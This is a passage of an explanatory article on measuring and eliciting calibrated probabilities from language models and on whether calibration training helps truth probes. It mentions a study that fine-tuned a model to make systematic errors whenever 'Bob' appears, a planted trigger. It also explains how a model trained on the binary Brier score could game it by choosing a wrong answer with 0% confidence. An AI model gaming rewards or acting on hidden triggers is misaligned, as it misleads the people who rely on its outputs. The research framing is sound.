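# Eliciting Calibrated Probabilities from Language Models, and Whether Calibration Training Makes Truth Easier to Detect Inside Them

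## What do calibration and truth detection mean for a language model?

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so researchers have looked for other signs of which answers to trust. One approach is to ask the model for a probability with each answer and check how well those probabilities match how often the answers are right. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to separate true statements from false ones using the numbers the model computes internally. Whether better calibration would make truth easier for a probe to detect is an open question, which two people raised in a short exchange under a forum post.

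On February 25, 2024, the pseudonymous researcher mishajw published *How well do truth probes generalise?* on the forum LessWrong. It tests whether a probe fitted to one kind of statement also works on others. mishajw wanted to know because if a language model had a single notion of truth, as people typically do, a single measurement inside the model would flag every assertion that contradicted what the model had learned. Most of the report concerns about 1,500 probes on the chat model Llama-2-13b-chat, but near the end mishajw remarks that many of them do worse than prompting the model to be calibrated.

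In response to that remark, a commenter guessed that training a model to report well-calibrated probabilities could give it "a clearer, more generalized representation of truth that would be easier to detect", but called this vague speculation. The commenter had been prompting models for a probability on each answer to a multiple-choice question to compute a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between probabilities and outcomes. mishajw replied that the experiment would be interesting and suggested a related one without training, which involves prompting the model to be calibrated, perhaps with a few worked examples, and checking whether the truth probes improve.

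The two proposals sound alike, but they intervene at different points in the machinery.

### Tokens, layers and weights

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their total so the probabilities add up to one. Software then picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

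Suppose a prompt ends with a four-option question and the word "Answer". The probabilities the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D are its answer-token probabilities. If the model also writes "I am 70% sure", that 70% is a stated probability. It is made of generated tokens, and nothing in the architecture forces it to equal the probability the model gave to the letter. Hu and Levy, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared models' answers to questions about language with probabilities read directly from the models. The answers were a poorer guide to linguistic knowledge, and the two measurements agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. *On the attribution of confidence* (2024) describes a method that uses neither number. Scientists sometimes ask a model the same question several times and attribute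 degrees of belief to it based on how its answers are distributed.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce probabilities for the next token. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token position. Llama-2-13b has 40 layers, and each of its hidden states has 5,120 numbers. The final layers convert hidden states into scores for the next token. We call the part of the computation that turns information in hidden states into words or numbers the "readout". A model could in principle have good information about an answer in its middle layers but a poor readout for it.

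Developers train the weights, which determine how each layer transforms its input, in stages. In pretraining, they adjust all the weights so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example dialogues and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal makes the better ones more likely. The commenter's calibration training would be part of post-training.

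Researchers with modest budgets often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze the original weights and learn a correction to selected weight matrices, each correction being the product of two thin matrices. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 163,840 trainable numbers instead of about 26 million. In another comment, mishajw roughly ranked interventions by how much they alter a model, from most to least, as pretraining, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and adding a single vector to the hidden state.

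A prompt changes the hidden states a model computes for that text, but not the model's weights. If asking for calibration improved a truth probe, the existing weights must already have been able to produce the clearer representation. A gain from training would not show whether the weights had come to encode something new or had made something they already encoded more prominent.

### Calibration and discrimination

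Calibration describes how well a set of probabilities matches a set of outcomes, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its probabilities are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, suppose a model gives 25% to every option of every four-option question. One option in four is right, so the options given 25% are right 25% of the time, but right and wrong options all get the same probability.

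That other ability is discrimination, which is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose a model is right half of the time and gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. It is grossly overconfident, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. Anyone who knew the pattern could change 99% to 100% and 95% to 0% and get perfect forecasts, with no new information from the model.

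Real models show some of this split. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions, using each model's highest softmax probability as its confidence. The probabilities were consistently miscalibrated, but in the models that did well on the questions, wrong answers had lower probabilities than right ones. Confidence also predicted correctness better in more accurate models, but the paper found no correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration error.

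This matters for the commenter's conjecture because training could improve calibration just by stretching or squeezing the scale on which a model reports its confidence. That might change only the readout and leave the hidden states no more informative than before. The Brier score partly protects against this because it rewards discrimination as well as calibration, so a model with better information gets a worse score if it reports 25% for everything. But even a real gain in discrimination could come from a readout that uses more of the information already in the hidden states.

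### What a linear probe is

To build a truth probe, a researcher feeds a model many statements labelled true or false and records the hidden state h at one layer, usually at the last token. The researcher then looks for a vector v, called a truth direction, for which the dot product v · h tends to be larger for true statements than for false ones. A simple method is to subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones; logistic regression is a common alternative. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe scores a new statement by how far its hidden state lies along v. A correctness probe is built the same way, except that the model answers questions and the researcher labels each hidden state by whether the answer was right. Both kinds of probe depend heavily on their labels. As mishajw notes, a probe fitted to human labels tends to track what people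 would mark as correct, which may differ from what the model has represented as correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) also cautions that a probe can learn the labelling task itself without revealing what the hidden states encode.

### True, correct, or merely likely

"Detecting truth" can refer to three different questions: whether a statement is true, whether the model's own answer is right, and whether a sentence is the kind of thing people write. These questions are easy to confuse because they often have the same answer.

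Suppose a researcher asks two models how long the Hundred Years' War lasted and offers (A) 87 years, (B) 100 years, (C) 116 years and (D) 130 years. The war ran from 1337 to 1453, so C is right. Each option yields a statement, and "The Hundred Years' War lasted 116 years" is true while the other three are false, regardless of which model is tested. The first model puts 55% on B and 35% on C and wrongly answers B, while the second correctly answers C. A working truth probe should score statement C highly in both models. A working correctness probe, applied just after each model has answered, should give a low score in the first model and a high one in the second.

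Likelihood is different again. A model trained to predict text may well give the sentence with "100 years" a higher probability than the true sentence, because it echoes the name of the war. Likelihood also depends on wording. "The Hundred Years' War went on for a hundred and sixteen years" has the same truth value as the shorter version but a different probability.

The form of the elicited probability determines which of these questions the model answers. A model that reports confidence only in its chosen option is estimating its own correctness. In the commenter's format, the model gives a probability for every option, so it estimates the truth of all four statements, including three it would not have picked. A reward based on that format is therefore more closely tied to truth in general than a reward for confidence in the model's own answer. Even so, a correctness probe that improved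 after calibration training would not by itself confirm the conjecture, which was about a general representation of truth.

Researchers have deliberately built cases where the model's answer differs from the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) fine-tuned a model to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the context. It trained probes only on contexts without Bob, then measured how well they could extract the right answer when Bob was present and the model's output was wrong. *Not One Belief* has a less contrived case, from dialogues with the model Qwen2.5-7B. The reading of a frozen probe (one fitted beforehand and reused unchanged) moved with the answer the model kept. The facts do not change during a conversation, so the probe's reading must depend at least partly on the model's current answer. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) also note that probing a model and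 querying it sometimes give different answers.

A model may misjudge its own answers, endorsing wrong ones or rejecting right ones. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) focuses on these cases because a probe that seems to detect correctness may instead be detecting the model's judgement of its answer. Under the paper's simple test, a supposed truth direction applied to a model's own responses should rank right ones above wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.5.

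Truth and likelihood are harder to separate, because most true sentences are also more probable than their false counterparts. One way to separate them is to use negated statements. "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false, but a model gives it a fairly high probability because "Beijing" and "China" often appear together. Replacing "China" with an unrelated country makes the sentence true but less probable. Another commenter under mishajw's report measured the correlation between truth and log probability in LLaMA-2-70B and found −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish–English translation. Truth probes still often worked well on these statements, which would be hard to explain if the probes tracked likelihood alone.

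The report relied on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers include common misconceptions and other likely-sounding falsehoods, which helps separate truth from likelihood. Separating truth from what people believe is harder. mishajw thought that the negated statements could not do it, and was not confident that TruthfulQA could either. One reader objected to the dataset's labels because they appear to treat a question about consciousness as settled. More recently, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, particularly on claims that people of a past era accepted, which are false but sound plausible. The paper partly addresses this concern with a probe that separates era-believed claims from era-false ones. That probe's direction is nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's,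 so acceptance in an era and truth seem to be distinct signals.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes a mechanism by which a model trained only to predict text could come to represent truth. It tests the mechanism in a toy world because truth in natural text is mixed up with style, topic and how often a phrase occurs. Each training example consists of two facts, each pairing a subject with an attribute, and every subject has exactly one correct attribute. A single random draw per example decides whether it is truthful or corrupted by noise, which mimics how some speakers are consistently more reliable than others. A model can predict the second attribute with confidence after a correct first one but should expect noise after a wrong one, so it predicts better if it detects early on whether the text is truthful and carries that information forward. This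 toy world reproduces the linear separation of true and false that researchers see in large models. If the same mechanism operates in natural text, a model represents truth because truth helps it predict what comes next, and we should expect truth and likelihood to be entangled in its hidden states from the start.

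## How are stated probabilities scored?

The commenter under mishajw's report scored models with the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often found it easier to predict which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that would give them no reason to report anything but what they believed. The same worry applies to language models, particularly when developers use the score as a training reward.

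### Two formulas with one name

Suppose a model gives each option k of a multiple-choice question a probability qₖ. Let yₖ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The multi-option Brier score for that question, which is the one Brier proposed, is

Σₖ (qₖ − yₖ)²

and researchers average it over all the questions. A model that puts 100% on the right option scores 0. The worst possible score is 2, for a model that puts 100% on a wrong option, because it is off by 1 on that option and by 1 on the right one.

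The binary Brier score uses only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. If that confidence is c, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is (c − y)², which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gives options A to D the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If A is right, the multi-option score is 0.22 and the binary score is 0.16. If B is right, the scores are 1.02 and 0.36.

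Papers use the name "Brier score" for different formulas. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) sums the squared errors over all the options. *WorldReasoner* (2026) uses only the confidence in the selected option, which is all its interface records, and calls the result "a reduced multiclass scoring rule". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) averages the squared errors over the answers a model lists. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) asks models for a probability on every answer but gives the binary formula, (c − y)². Readers need to check the formulas before comparing Brier scores across papers. On yes-or-no questions the multi-option score is exactly twice the binary one, but with more options there is no fixed conversion, because the binary score ignores how the model spread the rest of its probability.

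### Why honest probabilities score best

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than their actual probabilities. The rule is strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. Higher scores are better in the paper, so its signs are the reverse of the ones here.

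The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose option k is right with probability pₖ and the model reports qₖ. The option adds (qₖ − 1)² to the score if it is right and qₖ² if it is wrong, so on average it adds

pₖ(qₖ − 1)² + (1 − pₖ)qₖ² = qₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + pₖ = (qₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Summing over the options gives

expected score = Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

The report q appears only in the first sum, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The second sum is the expected penalty an honest forecaster still receives for being uncertain.

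If the true probabilities of options A, B, C and D are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, a model that reports them honestly has an expected Brier score of 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.58, where lower is better. A model that exaggerates and reports 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 scores almost zero when A is right but about 1.92 the other 40% of the time, so its expected score is about 0.77. That is slightly worse than the 0.75 it would get by giving every option 25%, even though it correctly identified the most likely option.

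Some natural alternatives fail this test. One is to score a model by the probability it put on the right option, with higher scores being better. Under that rule, the honest report above has an expected score of 0.42, while a report of 100% on A has an expected score of 0.6. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the equivalent rule for continuous quantities and find it improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Ordinary accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since a model gets the same score for choosing A whether it gives A 60% or 97%.

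The binary score is also strictly proper as long as the answer is fixed. If the model also chooses the answer, it can get a better score by choosing one that is probably wrong. In the example, choosing A with an honest confidence of 0.6 gives an expected binary score of 0.24, but choosing D with an honest confidence of 0.1 gives 0.09. A model trained only to minimize this score could do so by choosing an obviously wrong answer and giving it 0%. The training reward that Wang and colleagues adopt therefore adds a separate term for getting the answer right. The multi-option score doesn't need one, because it doesn't depend on which option the model picks.

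### What a guess is worth

A model that gives 25% to each of four options gets a multi-option score of 0.75 on every question. Its expected binary score is 0.1875, because its error is 0.75 when it is right, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.25 when it is wrong. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.1875 as the baseline for its test of stated confidence.

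A model can be more accurate than the guesser and still get a worse binary score than this. For example, a model that is right half of the time and always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated and twice as accurate as the guesser, but it scores 0.25. The expected binary score of an honest answer is c(1 − c), which is highest, and therefore worst, at 50%, so the guesser benefits from being fairly sure that its answer is wrong. The multi-option baseline is safer to interpret because the expected score of an honest report, 1 − Σₖ pₖ², is largest when all the options are equally likely. Any information that makes some options more likely than others brings it below 0.75.

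### Splitting the score into its parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the binary score into three terms, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives in a few lines. Group the answers by stated confidence. For each group, let w be its share of all answers, c the confidence and a the fraction of answers that were right, and let A be the model's overall accuracy. Then

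Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ w(c − a)²

resolution = Σ w(a − A)²

uncertainty = A(1 − A)

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower values are better, despite the name. Siegert shows that it equals how much the score would improve if each stated confidence were replaced with the accuracy of its group. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in accuracy. It equals how much better those corrected confidences score than giving the overall accuracy for every question.

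Three hypothetical models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The constant model gives every answer a 70% probability of being correct. The sorting model gives 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 50% on the other 50, of which it gets 25 right. The overconfident model sorts the questions into the same two groups but gives 99% instead of 90% and 80% instead of 50%.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Logarithmic score |
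|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Sorting | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Overconfident | 0.049 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.219 | 0.195 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model that gives every answer the same probability, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the same case to separate calibration from accuracy.

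The sorting model's AUROC comes from comparing each of its 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, and the two are tied in 850. Counting each tie as half gives 1,550 out of 2,100, or about 0.74.

The overconfident model has a slightly worse Brier score than the constant model, although it has useful information that the constant model lacks. Correcting its 99% to 90% and its 80% to 50% would lower its score to 0.17. Brier's paper has a similar real case, a series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, but only about half the time when that probability was 80% or more. Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust his scale, but warned that matching the observed frequencies was not enough to make forecasts useful, since the most useful ones are close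 to 0% or 100%.

Murphy's split makes the commenter's conjecture easier to test because it separates a change of scale from a gain in discrimination. If calibration training turned the overconfident model into the sorting model, the Brier score would fall by 0.049, all of it from the reliability term. An increase in resolution would be more interesting because it would show better discrimination. The uncertainty term can mislead, because in the binary score it depends on the model's own accuracy. If training raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, this term would fall from 0.21 to 0.16 even if nothing else changed. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores only on the same set of cases, but with the binary score, using the same questions doesn't guarantee that the scores are comparable.

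*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) does not draw this distinction, and groups the Brier score with ECE as a test of whether confidence matches accuracy. *Calibrated?* (2026) uses the Brier score as its main metric but does not treat it as a pure measure of calibration, and also reports ECE and AUROC.

The split is harder to apply when a model uses many different confidence values, because each group has only a few answers. Researchers usually merge nearby values into bins, but Siegert notes that the three terms may then no longer add up to the original score, because the values within a bin differ. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to other strictly proper scores and to more than two outcomes. With four options, however, each group should contain questions to which the model gave the same four probabilities, and such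 matches are likely to be rare.

### What the other measures miss

Expected calibration error, or ECE, uses the same groups as the reliability term but averages the absolute gaps, Σ w|c − a|. It's easy to interpret, since an ECE of 0.195 means that stated confidence differs from accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on average. But it doesn't measure resolution, so the constant and sorting models both score zero.

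The measured error also depends on the bins. Suppose a model gives 62% to some answers, of which 72% are right, and 68% to an equal number, of which 58% are right. In a single bin from 60% to 70%, the average confidence and the average accuracy are both 65%, so the measured error is zero. Splitting the bin at 65% would show a gap of 10 points in each half. Bins with few answers can also show an error when the model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model gives 70% to just ten answers, the gap between 70% and the fraction it gets right will average about 11 points by chance. Ten bins of equal width are common, and both ffrench-Constant and colleagues and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) use them.

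AUROC, by contrast, does not measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the sorting and overconfident models get the same value. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this a weakness for deployment, where people need to know what "90%" means. It is an advantage when comparing a model's stated confidence with a probe, because the probe's raw output is not a probability.

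Results from Wang and colleagues show how far these measures can disagree. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct for several possible answers to open-ended questions, with a confidence for each, but didn't require the confidences to add up to 100%. They then rescaled the confidences so that they did. Accuracy stayed at 29.6%, the Brier score improved from 0.421 to 0.306, and ECE improved from 0.435 to 0.302. But AUROC fell from 0.693 to 0.636, which means the confidences became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

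The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the right option. It is also strictly proper. In the earlier four-option example, the expected score is 1.09 for the honest report, 1.86 for the exaggerated one and 1.39 for a uniform guess. Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score has no upper limit. If a model gives 0% to an option that turns out to be right, its average becomes infinite, however well it did on every other question. This could easily happen with models that write round numbers, so researchers have to choose a minimum probability. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) prefers the Brier score because of how it handles confident mistakes. However, the Brier score barely distinguishes a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, which matters if the event is rare and serious.

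On any one question, the logarithmic score depends only on the probability the model gave the correct option, not on how it divided the rest among the wrong ones. If the first of four options is correct, the reports (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) both score 0.92. Their multi-option Brier scores are 0.48 and 0.72. The second is higher because that report puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option.

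The Brier score can be estimated even when a model's probabilities are unavailable. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) shows that two sampled answers are enough for an unbiased estimate, because the score depends only on how often a sample matches the truth and how often two samples match each other. The logarithmic score requires the probability itself. Pretraining minimises the logarithmic score of the next token, which encourages accuracy in the model's token probabilities but not in the percentages it writes out.

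## What do the probabilities of the answer tokens show?

Researchers often read a model's answer-token probabilities instead of asking it for a percentage. They take the probabilities that the next token after the question is A, B, C or D, and divide each by their total.

Suppose the four letters get 9%, 3%, 6% and 2%. The other 80% goes to tokens such as "The", which could begin a full sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by the 20% total gives 45%, 15%, 30% and 10%, which can be used to compute the multi-option Brier score. The division hides how little probability the letters got, so the total is worth checking.

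Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this method on pretrained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five worked examples. The largest models also did well on TruthfulQA, despite its tempting wrong answers. Across the BIG Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated.

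Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. It was worse when the model had to write out an option's text instead of its letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, because the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing it. Giving the model 20 worked examples didn't help. A model can do well on ordinary questions by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is true.

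### Scoring letters or full text

Researchers can also score the text of each option instead of its letter, by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. This works even if a model is bad at matching letters to options, but it has two other problems.

Long answer options tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. Length correction addresses this by averaging the log probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them up.

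The other problem is that some phrases are common whatever the question. Prior correction divides an option's probability by the probability the model gives the same text without the question. Suppose a model is asked how long the Hundred Years' War lasted. It gives "100 years" a probability of 6% with the question and 3% without it, and gives "116 years" 1% with the question and 0.05% without it. "100 years" has the higher uncorrected probability, but after correction it scores 2 and "116 years", the right answer, scores 20.

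These corrections can help pick an answer, but they make calibration harder to interpret. Renormalising turns the ratios of 2 and 20 into 9% and 91%, and pretraining does not optimise those percentages to match how often the model is right.

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared these methods on questions about irony, metaphor and other non-literal language. How well a model did depended on the method. Scoring letters gave the best and most stable results overall across the four models tested, although GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did slightly better when it wrote its answer freely. They measured accuracy and fit to human answers, not calibration, so their results don't show which method gives the best-calibrated probabilities.

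### When a model favours a letter

Scoring letters avoids the length problem, but a model may give a letter extra probability regardless of the answer it stands for. Suppose a model would assign 40% to 116 years, 30% to 100 years, 20% to 87 years and 10% to 130 years if the letters had no effect, but it doubles the weight of whichever option is labelled A. The table shows how reordering the options changes the probabilities.

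| Option | No letter preference | 116 years is A | 100 years is A | Average over four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 years (right) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 100 years | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 87 years | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 130 years | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Multi-option Brier score | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

The model has the same information about the war in every column, but its Brier score ranges from 0.26 to 0.72 and its top answer changes.

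Averaging over different orders of the options removes most of the distortion. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations of the list are enough to put each option under each letter once. In this example, averaging the log probabilities and renormalising would recover the original numbers exactly, because the preference multiplies A's weight by a fixed amount. Real preferences may depend on the question, so averaging would recover the numbers only approximately.

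Prior correction also removes the model's preference for certain letters, and it takes less compute. It divides each letter's probability by the probability the model gives that letter when the question is missing, which might be 40% for A and 20% for each of the others. Tsvilodub and colleagues included a version of this correction among their letter scores.

### Asking whether an answer is true

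Kadavath and colleagues also used a method they call P(True). The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and P(True) is the probability the model gives to A. This probability still depends on the option letters, so a tendency to choose A regardless of what it stands for would inflate it.

P(True) scores each answer separately, unlike the probabilities of competing options. This makes it closer to a measure of whether statements in general are true, at least when the model didn't write the answers itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested the 52-billion-parameter model on right answers and randomly chosen wrong ones from BIG Bench, and found it well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

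When the proposed answer is the model's own, P(True) estimates the model's correctness, which was harder. Without worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, though it still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC, so they seem to have helped the model give more accurate probabilities more than they helped it spot mistakes. Part of the difficulty may be that a model's own mistakes look plausible to it. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models.

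Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was true helped substantially for short answers but less for code and long mathematical solutions. The best Brier scores came from combining these samples with 20 worked examples. Brier scores can't be compared across model sizes here, because a small model that gets nearly every programming problem wrong can score well by always giving a P(True) near zero.

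P(True) treats answers separately, so its values can contradict each other. For example, the claim that the war lasted more than a century should get at least as much confidence as the claim that it lasted 116 years. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tested widely used confidence measures and found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common fixes for calibration error did not remove these contradictions.

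### What post-training does to the probabilities

Most of the models Kadavath and colleagues tested had only been pretrained. They also briefly tested one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people prefer. Its answer-token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. This didn't surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward.

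Dividing the model's token scores by 2.5 before applying the softmax function largely fixed the problem. This divisor, called the temperature, spreads the probabilities more evenly across the options. If a model gave one option 97% and the other three 1% each, a temperature of 2.5 would change those to about 68% and 11% each. The same temperature worked on three different evaluations.

The temperature adds no information about any particular question, so the RLHF model must have kept most of the information needed for good calibration, but on the wrong scale. Calibration training could fix such a model by learning the equivalent of this one number, which would give a truth probe no new information. However, Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could fix.

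The best-known example of the effect is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which compares calibration curves on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The curve is close to ideal for the pretrained model and much further off after post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) still found GPT-4 better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggested that calibration might improve with scale, but two models are too few to show a trend.

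More recent work helps explain which part of post-training is responsible. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three models from one lineage: the pretrained Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example dialogues, and a version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Fine-tuning on dialogues minimises the logarithmic score, as pretraining does, while DPO's objective is not a proper scoring rule. This difference may explain the result, though one lineage can't rule out other explanations. They measured calibration over the meanings of the models' answers, not over option letters, so the effect isn't limited to the multiple-choice format.

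The chat format may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) separated its effect from that of the training and found that both harm calibration. Models were significantly more confident in an answer when the chat format presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. P(True) could therefore give different numbers for a chat model depending on whether the proposed answer is in the model's turn or the user's.

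### Fifteen chat models

Plaut and colleagues ran the broadest test of answer-token probabilities in chat models. Their 15 models ranged from Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of the questions correctly, to GPT-4o, which answered 87% correctly. The test used five multiple-choice datasets and two prompt wordings, with no worked examples. Each model wrote a short reply, and a program searched it for the first token that indicated an option. The confidence score was that token's probability, without renormalising over the option letters. If the program found no such token, the reply counted as wrong with a confidence of zero.

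The miscalibration was overconfidence, and the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07. With only 15 models, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.56 to 0.46, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. But it counts against the idea that miscalibration disappears as chat models become more capable.

Discrimination, by contrast, tended to improve with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81 between AUROC and accuracy. AUROC ranged from 0.525 for Falcon 7B, barely better than chance, to 0.842 for GPT-4o. Six of the 15 models are Llama models, so the 15 are not fully independent cases. Still, capability alone doesn't determine how well a model's probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were both right about 67% of the time, but their AUROCs were 0.597 and 0.756.

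AUROC also varied by dataset. On WinoGrande, where the task is to identify what an ambiguous word or blank refers to, it averaged only 0.579, even though the models were about as accurate there as on the other datasets. GPT-4o still reached 0.783. Plaut and colleagues suspect that the dataset's deliberately tricky questions caused the low average.

They also checked whether their results depended on how they measured confidence. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply made some models underconfident, but calibration error still didn't correlate with accuracy. Adding five worked examples didn't improve calibration, although it had for Anthropic's pretrained models.

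Miscalibrated probabilities can still be useful for deciding when a model should decline to answer. In one test, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and declining scored zero. Plaut and colleagues used just 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold for each model. On a scale where answering everything correctly earns 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9, but it declined about 46% of the questions. GPT-4o had fewer mistakes to avoid, and its score rose only from 59.9 to 61.4.

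The study can't show that post-training caused the miscalibration, because it excluded pretrained models, which often failed to answer in the required format. The comparisons of models before and after post-training are better evidence of this effect. Together, these results suggest that post-training often distorts the scale of a model's probabilities but leaves much of their ability to rank answers intact.

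### When the interface hides the probabilities

These methods require access to token probabilities. Plaut and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini because the interface didn't provide these probabilities. Without them, researchers can have the model write its confidence in words or numbers, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

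If a model answers C in 70 of 100 samples, the estimated probability of C is 70%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. That is precise enough for many purposes, but not for distinguishing 99% from 99.9%. Estimating an average score over many questions takes far fewer samples per question, as the two-sample estimate of the Brier score shows. P(True) can be estimated the same way, by counting how often the model answers "True".

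For reasoning models, sampling may be better even when token probabilities are available. Once a model has written out reasoning that concludes the answer is C, the token C will usually have a probability close to 100%, even if the model might have reached a different answer on another attempt. Sampling several complete responses averages over the different lines of reasoning the model could follow.

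Counting answers measures how consistent a model is, and a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. On open-ended questions, answers can also vary and still be correct. Kadavath and colleagues tried using the spread of a model's sampled answers to predict whether it could solve a programming problem. This worked less well for larger models, because they often found several correct solutions.

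## How can a prompt make a model state calibrated probabilities?

When an interface doesn't provide token probabilities, the alternative that takes the least computation is to have the model write a probability in its reply. This number depends heavily on the prompt. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model chose the same option under three prompts but stated confidences of 98%, 95% and 60%. The 60% came from a prompt that required the model to divide 100% among all the options. Prompts like this usually reduce overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, but they do less to help distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

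### Ways to ask

These templates are for a question with four options, such as the one about the Hundred Years' War. The simplest asks for one number.

> Choose A, B, C or D, and give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your choice is correct.

A prompt that asks for one answer and a confidence provides enough to compute the binary Brier score, but not the multi-option one. The model can also answer without considering any other option. A top-k prompt instead asks for several guesses, such as two when k = 2.

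> Give your two best answers and the probability that each one is correct.

A prompt can ask the model for several guesses with a probability for each, and researchers treat the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer. The idea comes from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. A prompt can also ask for a probability distribution over every option.

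> Give a probability for each of A, B, C and D. The four numbers must add up to 100.
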